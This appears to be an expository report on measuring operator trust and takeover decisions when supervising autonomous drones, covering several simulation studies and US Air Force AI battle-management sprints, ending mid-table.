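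A new version of the software still needs a new test. The Georgia Tech team's Collision Avoidance pilot lengthened missions by up to 20% in one experiment and by 60% in the next. The pilot had the same name and the same kind of barrier in both experiments, but the ships and search conditions were different.

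## Measuring trust in simulated reconnaissance

Takeovers are only indirect evidence of how much an operator trusts the software. Trust is an attitude, and a takeover shows reliance, which is what the operator does with the controls. Researchers often count takeovers as a sign of distrust because operators who trust the software are more likely to leave it in control. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes trust and reliance as generally positively correlated. The strength of the correlation varies widely, because workload, risk and the software's performance also affect whether people use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. The trust participants reported differed substantially from the trust their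 behaviour suggested.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort trust measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Two experiments with simulated reconnaissance aircraft each collected self-reports and behavioural measures. In both experiments, it is easy to mistake something else for trust.

### Manual photographs as a measure of distrust

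The four-drone experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared manual labelling of soldiers with advice, consent and veto. Each participant did a five-minute mission in every condition, with the order rotated between people. The researchers told participants that the drones would be right about 90% of the time. In each mission, the drones flew past two of the 26 targets without photographing them. In every condition except manual, they also mislabelled two of the 24 they photographed.

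After each mission, participants rated their trust in the drones on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Participants could also photograph a target themselves if they thought a drone had missed it, and the researchers treated these manual photographs as a behavioural measure of distrust. They took the idea from driving simulators, where taking the wheel before a possible collision suggests low trust in the car.

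| Average | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Effectiveness of the team (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Stress, like workload, was significantly lower under consent and veto. Ratings of coordination barely changed, from 3.21 to 3.38 on a four-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of participants skipped that question, and the researchers suspect that people did not feel they were coordinating with the drones.

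Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.26). Participants took the most manual photographs under advice, followed by consent, and these differences were significant when tested alone (p = 0.039). But the joint test of ratings and photographs was just short of significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence is tentative.

The photographs are also a doubtful measure of distrust. The drones missed two targets in every mission, and participants found more of these under advice and consent, where they also took the most photographs. Photographing a soldier the drones had missed counted as distrust, even though it was part of doing the job well.

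The researchers give a different explanation for the lower count in each of the other two conditions. In the manual condition, participants may have been too busy labelling to take photographs. In the veto condition, they had plenty of time but may have become complacent. Either problem could have lowered the count without any difference in trust.

The researchers also removed six people because their trust ratings or photograph counts were at least two standard deviations from the average. If the two measures were unrelated and normally distributed, this rule would remove about four of the 47 people it applied to even if nobody was unusual. It can also exclude the people who trust the drones least or step in most often, whose behavior is part of what a study of trust should measure.

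### What trust questionnaires can detect

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single trust score, analysts reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that 7 becomes 1, then average all twelve.

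A single score makes sense only if trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Brühlmann and co-authors, 2024) tested this with 1,485 people, who observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The answers did not fit one scale and suggested two, one for trust and one for distrust.

The difference matters for takeover. A newcomer with no opinion of a drone might give both statements quoted above a 4. An experienced operator who admires how the drone flies, but has twice seen it report a target that wasn't there, might give both a 6. After reversal, the second 6 becomes a 2, so both people average 4 on these two statements. The experienced operator is surely more likely to check the drone's reports, but researchers could tell the two people apart only if they scored trust and distrust separately.

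The questionnaire was also developed less rigorously than its popularity suggests. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), its developers tested single words but did not report how they turned them into the statements in the final version. Some of these statements also fit drones poorly. A drone that misses a soldier in the shade is unreliable, but few people would call it deceptive.

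Researchers have also written questionnaires about trust in robots. On the TPS-HRI, a trust scale for human-robot interaction, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways, such as functioning successfully. They can skip items that don't apply. Percentages are easier to compare with a robot's actual record than ratings from 1 to 7. But the overall score also covers things like how well the robot communicates, so a score of 80% doesn't mean people expect the robot to complete 80% of its missions.

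Any of these questionnaires can detect a difference in general attitude between two groups, or between the start and end of an experiment, but not when the attitude changed. Suppose an operator's trust is at 70% before a mission, falls to 40% when the drone nearly hits a mast, and recovers to 65% by the end. A questionnaire given before and after the mission would record a five-point drop and miss the period when a takeover was most likely.

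### Reporting trust during a mission

Researchers can track such changes by asking for trust reports during the mission. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* with 51 people, who supervised a formation of simulated robots as it searched a square 50 kilometres wide for 30 survivors. Participants used a slider to set how far the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. Participants could also solve subtraction problems for extra points.

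Before each session, participants filled in a 14-question version of the TPS-HRI, which set their starting level of trust. During the session, they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each rise or fall moved the recorded level by five percentage points. If a participant made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused.

These reports can show that trust began to fall just after a particular failure, but they are worse at showing how far it fell. A participant whose trust drops from 70% to 30% after one bad mistake has to report eight falls in a row to record the full drop. The recorded level also depends on the starting questionnaire, so an error there shifts every later value.

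Reporting trust may also change what researchers are trying to measure. Like questions about situation awareness, it distracts people from the task, and being asked every 45 seconds may make them look for reasons to change their minds. Researchers could check for this by having some participants fly the same missions without reporting and comparing how often the two groups intervene.

Williams and colleagues used the reports to fit a model that predicts each person's trust from one moment to the next:

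next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + constant

Recent performance compares how quickly the robots have lately been finding survivors with their longer-term rate. The model uses separate parameters for good and poor performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises. From these parameters, the researchers describe 59% of participants as ambivalent, with roughly balanced reactions. They call 33% pessimistic, meaning quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% optimistic, meaning the reverse.

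These labels need some caution. The exact percentages fit groups of 29, 16 and 4 people, which add up to 49 rather than 51, and four people is a small sample for describing a type. For the pessimistic group, B is negative for both good and poor performance so, taken literally, the model predicts that finding survivors faster lowers these people's trust. The model may capture how their trust drifted over a session more than how they reacted to the robots.

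The study also can't show whether falling trust leads to takeover. Participants moved the slider as a normal part of the job, so moving it did not mean the software had made a mistake.

### An AI teammate with three modes

A later experiment by the Georgia Tech group that built the ship-search simulator let people choose how closely to control an AI teammate. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), each participant had their own aircraft and a teammate aircraft flown by rule-based software. Together they had four minutes to classify targets as neutral or hostile and identify the hostile targets' weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range and risking damage. The software's aircraft could take more damage than the participant's.

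The participant could switch the teammate between three modes at any time:

- In Auto, the software decides what to look for and where, and flies there.
- In Priorities, the person chooses the type of search and the part of the map, and the software plans the flying.
- In Override, the person sends the aircraft to a point or makes it hold its position, and the software's own planning is off.

Override is takeover in the full sense. Priorities is closer to goal-setting, unless the person changes the search area halfway through a round.

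The 60 participants, nearly all regular video-game players, formed three equal groups. One group read a six-page description of how the software made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another practised one round with the AI teammate. The control group learned the commands but got no detailed information and practised without the teammate. Everyone then played four rounds on the same four maps.

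Bowers and colleagues logged the time in each mode and paused the game every minute to test situation awareness, asking each person 48 questions in all. After the last round, participants rated their workload and trust, and took a three-question quiz on what the software would do in a given situation.

| | Read the description | Practised with the AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
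| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz answers correct, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly between the groups, and situation awareness was similar. People who had practised with the AI reported more effort and frustration than the others. All groups kept the teammate in Priorities more than 70% of the time. People who had read the description used Override more and Auto less than the other groups, while those who had practised with the AI used Auto the most in the first two rounds.

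The trust questionnaire adds almost nothing to this. Bowers and colleagues wrote their own, with 17 to 23 questions, and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. An alpha that high means people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, so the questions measured something in common, but not necessarily trust. The paper gives no trust scores for the three groups. Even if it did, a single questionnaire after four rounds couldn't separate the effect of the preparation from the effect of the experience that followed.

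The time in each mode is more informative, but Override use is not a measure of distrust. The people who used Override most had read that the software's aircraft could withstand more damage. They controlled its path more closely, but they also tended to rely on it more for the riskiest task, identifying weapons. Avoiding Auto did not always reflect a low opinion of the software either. Six people in the reading and control groups said they were hesitant to use Auto because they didn't understand it.

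Leaving the software alone is just as ambiguous. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that people may rely on a system whether or not they consider it trustworthy, and their behaviour would look identical. In the Georgia Tech experiment, some participants never sent the teammate a command in any of the four rounds, while others steered it with waypoints. The level of control had no significant effect on the score overall, but seven participants gave so many waypoint commands that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round.

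### Four outcomes of a decision to take over

A count of takeovers is much more useful when researchers know which ones were needed, meaning that the software would have lost the mission without them. This gives four possible outcomes: the operator makes a needed takeover, misses a needed one, makes an unneeded one, or avoids an unneeded one.

Suppose three operators each supervise the same 100 missions, of which the software alone would lose 20.

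| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers made | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| Needed takeovers missed | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Unneeded takeovers made | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Unneeded takeovers avoided | 76 | 64 | 64 |
| Total takeovers | 20 | 20 | 35 |

Two rates describe each operator's judgement:

- catch rate = needed takeovers made ÷ missions the software would lose
- false-takeover rate = unneeded takeovers made ÷ missions the software would win

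Operators A and B both took over 20 times, but A's catch rate was 16/20, or 80%, and A's false-takeover rate was 4/80, or 5%. For B, both rates were 20%. Operator B was no more likely to take over when the software was about to fail than when it was about to succeed, and could have done as well by choosing missions at random.

Operator C took over far more often than A, with a catch rate of 95% and a false-takeover rate of 20%. This could look like worse judgement, but it may be only a greater readiness to act. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates the two:

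d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-takeover rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. For C, it is 1.64 − (−0.84), also about 2.5, and for B it is zero. Operators A and C are equally good at telling failing missions from successful ones, but C steps in on weaker evidence.

Whether A or C is more useful depends on how often unneeded takeovers lose the mission. Assume that every needed takeover saves it. If a quarter of unneeded takeovers lose the mission, A and C both add 15 wins and B adds none. C, who takes over more readily, adds more wins than A if that share is lower and fewer if it is higher.

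The same distinction helps to explain the rates of recovered failures (r) and lost successes (l), which determine the gain over autonomy. r is the catch rate multiplied by the share of needed takeovers that succeed, and l is the false-takeover rate multiplied by the share of unneeded takeovers that lose the mission. An operator with a low r may therefore be bad at noticing failures or bad at flying out of them, and the two problems require different training.

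To fill in the table, researchers need to know what the software would have done. If the operator took over, the researchers can rerun the mission with the same seed and no takeover, repeating it several times if chance still affects the result.

The experiments also have to include both missions where takeover is needed and missions where it isn't. None of the takeovers that Andersson and Othman analysed was needed, so their data can give a false-takeover rate but no catch rate. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, the drones missed two targets per mission, so one person's catch rate for manual photographs could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers could still have pooled the 41 participants' results, giving 82 missed targets in each condition, and counted manual photographs of those targets separately to distinguish useful corrections from unnecessary ones.

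### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the software actually is, so higher trust is not always better. If the software wins 90% of its missions, an operator who expects it to win 60% will probably step in too often, and one who expects 99% will probably miss some of its failures. Raising the first operator's trust would be an improvement only up to 90%. Yet Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues observe in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that designers and researchers routinely treat trust as a goal, even though it may not predict reliance perfectly.

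*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) measures calibration error as the gap between trust and reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In one scenario, average trust in robots that were 40% reliable ended at 73, an error of about 33 points. In another, trust in robots that were 90% reliable ended at 38, an error of about 52. The people in these teams were simulated too, and Kalluri set their initial trust at 70 in the first scenario and 20 in the second, so the figures are not evidence about real operators. They do illustrate how someone choosing between robots by trust score could pick the less reliable one.

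Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, which by this standard may be a good result. The drones found about 92% of the targets in every condition and labelled 92% correctly in the conditions where they did the labelling, so well-calibrated trust should have stayed about the same. But some participants described the drones as more accurate under consent than under advice. The researchers suspect that the wording contributed, since a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy under advice but has "marked" him as one under consent.

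Trust ratings on a ten-point scale can't establish calibration, because nobody knows whether a 7 means a 70% chance of success. It is better to ask participants before each mission how likely the software is to complete it alone, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

Measures of trust shouldn't rely only on averages. Suppose the software succeeds in 95% of missions in calm weather and 55% in strong wind, and half the missions take place in each condition. An operator who always forecasts 75% will be exactly right on average but won't know when to step in. Comparing forecasts with results separately for calm and windy missions would reveal this problem.

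Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee good takeover decisions, because operators also have to judge their own ability. In strong wind, taking over raises the chance of winning only if the operator would win more than 55% of those missions. Someone who judges the software correctly but overrates their own flying will still take over too often. Researchers should therefore also ask operators to forecast how likely they are to succeed after taking over.

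### When operators rarely take over

An operator who takes over only twice in 100 missions may trust the software, or may be overloaded, inattentive, or hampered by controls that are too awkward to use in time. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites work by Biros and colleagues in which a high workload led people to use automation even when they had little trust in it. If the software rarely fails, two takeovers may be the right number, and the catch rate would show whether they were.

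If the catch rate is low, other data can help to explain why:

| Possible reason | Data to collect | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much trust | Forecasts of the software's success | Forecasts well above the actual success rate |
| Overload | Workload ratings and scores on a side task | More needed takeovers in quieter missions |
| Poor interface | Abandoned commands, and the time people need to take over when told to | People identify the problem but act late or not at all |
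| Inattention | Eye tracking and questions during pauses | People don't know what the aircraft was doing |

Some simulators already collect part of this information. In the four-drone experiment, the display marked every event the participant had opened. Under veto, researchers could use these marks to separate people who looked at a wrong label and accepted it from those who never looked. The first group misjudged the label, while the second may have been overloaded, complacent or unaware that anything needed checking. In the survivor search, scores on the subtraction problems could show whether people intervened less when they were busy.

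The reasons can also overlap. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* points out that people who trust a system tend to monitor it less, so inattention may result from trust. An operator who looks away after forecasting a 99% chance of success has probably decided that watching is unnecessary, but if the forecast was only 60%, the operator more likely has something else to do.

Researchers could get firmer answers by changing one possible cause at a time. For example, they could remove the side task in half the missions, or replace a menu with a single takeover button. If the catch rate rises while forecasts of the software's success stay the same, the workload or the controls were part of the problem.

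Such data would also help explain why some participants never sent their AI teammate a command. They had their own aircraft to fly, so they may have been satisfied with the teammate or too busy to direct it. During the pauses, Bowers and colleagues asked participants where both aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. Participants who kept answering correctly about the teammate were probably leaving it alone on purpose, while those who couldn't place it on the map had stopped supervising it.

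## Supervising several drones when something goes wrong

A person supervising several drones may be looking at one when a fault develops in another. In a 2024 simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested whether a software assistant would help (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). They call the study exploratory because they mainly wanted to try out measures and methods for later experiments.

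### Four drones over a wildfire

All ten participants held the US certificate for flying small drones commercially. They had flown drones for 115 hours on average, and nine had also flown crewed aircraft. Each supervised four drones that followed set routes to map a fire and the lines bulldozers had cleared to stop it.

Participants could intervene with ready-made commands called "plays". One play sent a drone back to base, another landed it immediately at a set site, and a third gave it part of another drone's route. All three replaced the route the software was following, so using one was a takeover, although the software still flew the drone.

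Each participant flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without, in a balanced order. Every mission contained one scripted problem. In the low-complexity missions, one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and the best response was to send that drone home and give its route to another. In the high-complexity missions, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones, and a single play could send them all home.

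The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever it changed. Participants could type "why" to get the reasons. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it for the right drones, so the participant only had to execute it. The researchers had scripted the risk scores and messages in advance.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
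| Executed a play, battery fault | 2 of 10 people | 10 of 10 |
| Executed a play, poor visibility | 5 of 10 people | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first play, battery fault | 77.5 seconds | 43.0 seconds |
| Average time to first play, poor visibility | 66.8 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
| Workload (weighted NASA-TLX) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.55 |

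Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. But the assistant seems to have had a large effect on whether people acted. Eight people acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and nobody acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. For poor visibility, five people changed, all in the same direction, which gives 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. The researchers hadn't planned this test, so the result should be checked in a larger experiment.

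The response times probably understate the assistant's benefit because they leave out everyone who never acted. The averages without the assistant come from only two people for the battery fault and five for poor visibility.

The ratings hardly differed, probably because people who missed a fault had little reason to report a high workload or poor awareness. Participants later rated the assisted control station higher than the unassisted one for giving them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5, p = 0.045). Nine of the ten strongly agreed that the assistant was useful.

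The low-complexity fault also seems to have been harder to deal with than the bad weather. It affected one of the four drones and took two plays to resolve fully, while the bad weather affected all four and took one play. A better label would separately describe how hard an event is to notice and how hard it is to fix, since these can differ.

The experiment can't show what the human operator added. Nine of the ten people followed the assistant's recommendation in both assisted missions, so software that executed the recommended play automatically would have done much the same, probably sooner. The tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. A useful follow-up would include a condition in which the software acts alone and some wrong recommendations for people to correct.

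### How many aircraft one person can supervise

A traditional way to estimate an operator's capacity, known as fan-out, uses the time a drone can safely go without attention (neglect time) and the time the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time):

number of drones = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is how long a drone that needs help waits because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed. If a drone can go 100 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of work, one person can handle six drones when there is no waiting. If the operator also takes 20 seconds to notice each problem, the calculated limit falls to 3.5, so one person can handle three drones.

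*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system where operators only handled exceptions.

The formula uses averages, so it is of little use when two problems occur at once. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a wildfire simulation in which certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant. The pilots took radio instructions from an "air boss" and had to keep their aircraft away from other traffic. The researchers tracked heart rate, eye movements, muscle activity and voice, and asked the pilots to rate their workload on a seven-point scale. The pilots could supervise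 four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at once from distant locations. The article doesn't give scores or the number of participants, so it is unclear how large the drop was or what counted as success.

The same laboratory found no such limit with far more drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested pilots from the delivery company Wing in hour-long simulated shifts, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air in the first session and 80 to 100 in the second. In each shift, one crewed aircraft passed through, then two at once, and finally bad weather arrived. The researchers estimated overall workload from body sensors and found that it generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions.

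Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That claim is too strong, because the busiest condition had only six pilots, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also did the busier session second, when practice could have offset the extra work.

The result is still plausible for Wing's drones, which can respond to unexpected events without help. The researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that pilots would not need to pause deliveries. A drone that rarely needs help has a very long neglect time, so the formula gives a large fleet size. The wildfire pilots had only four aircraft but had to steer them around traffic while answering the radio. A limit such as "four aircraft per operator" therefore means little without a description of what the aircraft can handle alone and how often several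 will need help at the same time.

### Cues for a commander who looks away

In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 people, mostly students in military training, each played a mission commander protecting a convoy. Three simulated operators, rather than the participant, flew three drones that scouted ahead for missiles. The commander could stop or reroute the convoy, reassign drones and request help from a surveillance aircraft.

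An eye tracker tracked the commander's gaze on the main map. If something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box flash. Each participant completed one mission with these cues and one without, with the order balanced across participants. The researchers interrupted every mission twice with another task, so that the commander then had to work out what had changed.

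The score ran from 0 to 100, with 50% of the weight on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on mission time and 15% on reports of late air strikes. Participants learned these priorities in the tutorial. On average, they scored significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013).

But the improvement was clear only among people who had the cues in their second mission (p < 0.001). Those who had them first did about equally well in both missions (p = 0.77). Jei and colleagues suggest that people benefited most from the cues after some experience without them. A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues each raised the score by about the same amount, so for people who had the cues first, practice made up for losing them in the second mission. The average benefit can still be real because the order was balanced.

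It is less clear how the cues helped, since 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed them. The other 12% amounts to three people, and the paper quotes three who remembered the messages and found them useful. Jei and colleagues suggest that cues can influence decisions unconsciously, but the cues did not significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. An extra condition with the same cues on a fixed schedule, regardless of where the commander was looking, would show whether the eye tracker contributed anything.

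### A blocked exit in a damaged building

Some people argue that operators need manual flying skills for emergencies, even if software normally does the flying. Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Lab designed an experiment to test this, using a real drone indoors rather than a simulator. According to the Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Experimental Overview*, the plan was to recruit 36 people and divide them into three groups:

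- trained on manual control with on-screen joysticks, and tested on it
- trained on both manual and supervisory control, and tested on supervisory control
- trained on supervisory control only, and tested on it

In supervisory control, the participant set waypoints and the drone flew between them. The mission was to fly into a damaged nuclear plant, read a control panel and fly out. After reading the panel, the participant heard an explosion, and the researchers changed the building so that the drone couldn't leave the way it had come.

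The lab predicted that before the explosion, supervisory control would be better than manual control, and the two groups using supervisory control would do equally well. After the explosion, it expected the group with both kinds of training to do better than the group trained only in supervision.

Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reports that the supervision-only group outperformed the manual group, as expected, but that the group with both kinds of training did unexpectedly badly. That group should have done at least as well as the supervision-only group if the extra training had made no difference before the explosion and helped afterwards. Kim concludes that additional training can damage existing skills.

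In a later analysis, *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues were more cautious about the interfaces. People tended to complete the task more often with supervisory control, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also modelled how participants moved between control actions, and found that people with both kinds of training were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than those trained only in supervision.

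Mary Cummings, a co-author of that analysis, described a similar pattern at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). In what she called a limited experiment, supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow people down in a simulated accident, though it was no worse than manual control. The proceedings don't identify the experiment, so it may not be the one covered in that analysis.

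These results are weak evidence against teaching manual flying to people who may have to take over. The group with both kinds of training had no joysticks in the test, so they couldn't use their manual skills directly when the exit closed. A better test would let them switch to manual control during the emergency, as a real takeover might require.

### Choosing the faults

An off-nominal event is a fault or surprise that researchers write into a scenario, and the choice of event partly determines what an experiment can measure. The explosion in Duke's experiment came with a loud noise, so it tested how people replanned, not whether they noticed a problem. The draining battery tested both, and most people without the assistant failed to notice the problem.

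Researchers who invent faults may favour those that a person can fix, which makes takeover look more valuable than it is. They can avoid this by running the software alone through thousands of varied missions and drawing faults from the missions it fails. Some of the faults they choose should be ones that a person can't fix either. The missions that need no takeover should include alarming events that the software handles well, such as a gust that pushes a drone towards a tree before the software corrects its course.

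Researchers should change the details between missions. Adams and colleagues used different aircraft encounters in their two sessions so that pilots couldn't rely on memory of what they had done before. But the events always came in the same order, and the pilots knew roughly when the weather report would change. Researchers should also vary the timing and decide in advance which responses count as correct.

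### One fault in twenty missions

The NASA pilots had a problem in every mission, so by the second or third mission they had good reason to expect one. Real operators may fly for weeks without a fault. This difference in expectation matters because the same warning sign is more likely to indicate a real fault when faults are common.

Suppose a flickering battery reading is ten times as likely in a mission with a fault as in one without. If half of all missions have a fault, a flicker indicates a fault 10 times out of 11 (91%). If one mission in twenty has a fault, there are 19 normal missions for each faulty one, and the probability falls to 10 out of 29 (34%). A sensible operator might take over in the first case and keep watching in the second. Both the catch rate and the false-takeover rate would then be higher in the experiment than in real operations.

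Making faults rare lengthens an experiment. If missions last 15 minutes and one in twenty has a fault, researchers see one fault per five hours of flying on average. If the operator catches half the faults, they see one needed takeover per ten hours. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 faults, even if every fault counts as an independent observation.

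| Share of missions with a fault | Flying time for 96 faults | Missions without a fault | Chance that a flicker means a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mission | 24 hours | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 48 hours | 96 | 91% |
| One in twenty | 480 hours | 1,824 | 34% |

The first row gives no information about unneeded takeovers in normal missions. The last row gives plenty, but requires 24 people to fly for 20 hours each. Some people would also see more faults than others by chance. If each mission independently has a 5% chance of a fault, 36% of people who fly twenty missions will never see one, and 26% will see two or more.

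An operator who supervises several drones encounters faults more often. If each of four drones independently has a 5% chance of a fault during a mission, about 19% of missions will contain at least one. This is a realistic way to collect more takeovers if the operator would supervise four drones in real use.

Another option is to use only each person's first fault. Researchers tell participants that faults are rare, place one fault at a random point among twenty missions, and stop once it has happened. Each person flies 10.5 missions on average, so 96 people need about 250 hours instead of 480. Nobody has learned from an earlier fault in the test, but the researchers need many more participants because each provides only one chance to observe a needed takeover.

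If neither option is feasible, researchers can put faults in half of the missions for most participants and in one mission in twenty for a smaller group. They won't be able to estimate the smaller group's catch rate precisely, but a large difference between the groups would be a reason not to apply the main results to real operations.

### Who should fly, and after what training

Participants in these experiments had very different backgrounds. NASA and Oregon State used certified pilots, Jei and colleagues mostly used military students, and Duke recruited from its university community. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) reports a drone triage simulation with seven participants, all of whom had played games requiring fast keyboard input. They trained for five minutes before a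 task of about five minutes.

The best participants are the people who would do the job, and they aren't always pilots. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, compared pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background in a drone simulator and found no significant differences between the groups. Supervising drones on a map may have as much in common with directing air traffic as with flying an aircraft.

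Each group has different gaps to fill before a comparison is fair. The following are reasonable starting points for training, which a pilot study should check:

| Participants | What they probably bring | What they need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Few habits from other systems | Airspace rules, the controls, and how to take over |
| Gamers | Speed with maps and keyboards | The same, plus the cost of losing a real drone |
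| Licensed drone pilots | Knowledge of weather and airspace | Supervising several drones, and when to leave the software alone |
| Military crews | Procedures and radio discipline | The software's usual failures, and any change in who does what |

Too little training makes the hybrid arm's gain over the human-only arm look too large and its gain over the autonomous arm look too small. The human-only score falls most, because those participants have to make every decision. The hybrid score also falls, because participants take over clumsily, while the autonomous score stays the same.

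A fixed training time is a poor standard because people learn at different speeds. Jei and colleagues made participants repeat a practice mission until they finished with at least 25% of the convoy's health and had used the main commands. At Duke, participants had to pass a final practice flight but could attempt it as many times as they needed, according to the Humans and Autonomy Lab's *Training Overview*. A takeover study should set a similar test, including at least one successful takeover, for each form of control and report how many attempts people needed.

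Practising takeovers exposes participants to faults, which leads them to expect more. Researchers can reduce this effect by using different faults in training and in the test, and by scheduling several uneventful missions in between. They should also tell participants how rare faults will be.

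## Planning air battles with AI recommendations

NASA's wildfire assistant recommended one response to a fault, and the pilot only had to carry it out. The US Air Force has tested software that offers many plans at once to battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons to use against which targets. It calls the tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) and held three in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, programmers built a tool within about two weeks and tried it with military crews in a simulated battle.

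Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force group in charge of the sprints, told SIGNAL Media that the group also wanted to learn whether companies had ready-made tools it could buy. The sprints therefore served procurement as well as research. The Air Force has released the results through press releases and interviews.

### The sprints of 2025 and 2026

DASH 1 took place in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the task as working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking a target to arranging a rescue. Four companies and a military team built tools for this task. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without the tools, then similar scenarios with them.

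DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and a military team watched crews work unaided, built tools for them, and then compared crews working without the tools with crews using them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes software that turned each task into a ranked list of weapons for the battle manager to choose from.

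In DASH 3, held in September, participants developed courses of action, or sequences of steps that would achieve a commander's aim. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven software teams worked with US, Canadian and British operators. The problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

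The Air Force has held at least two more experiments in 2026. One in May linked three tools, each handling the task from one of the 2025 sprints. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says his team had taken up to an hour to do one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time with the software, though the team had also gained a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

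The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) covers another DASH, held in July 2026. Henley writes that crews did baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, while other software measured both in real time. The announcement gives no performance figures.

### Who produced each number

The 2025 figures come from the official accounts, Ohlund, and Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer in the same group. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Claude's figures for DASH 2.

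| Sprint | Published result | Whose performance |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Average decision time fell seven-fold | People with machines, against people alone |
| DASH 1 | Answers to more than twice as many problems | Machines, against people alone |
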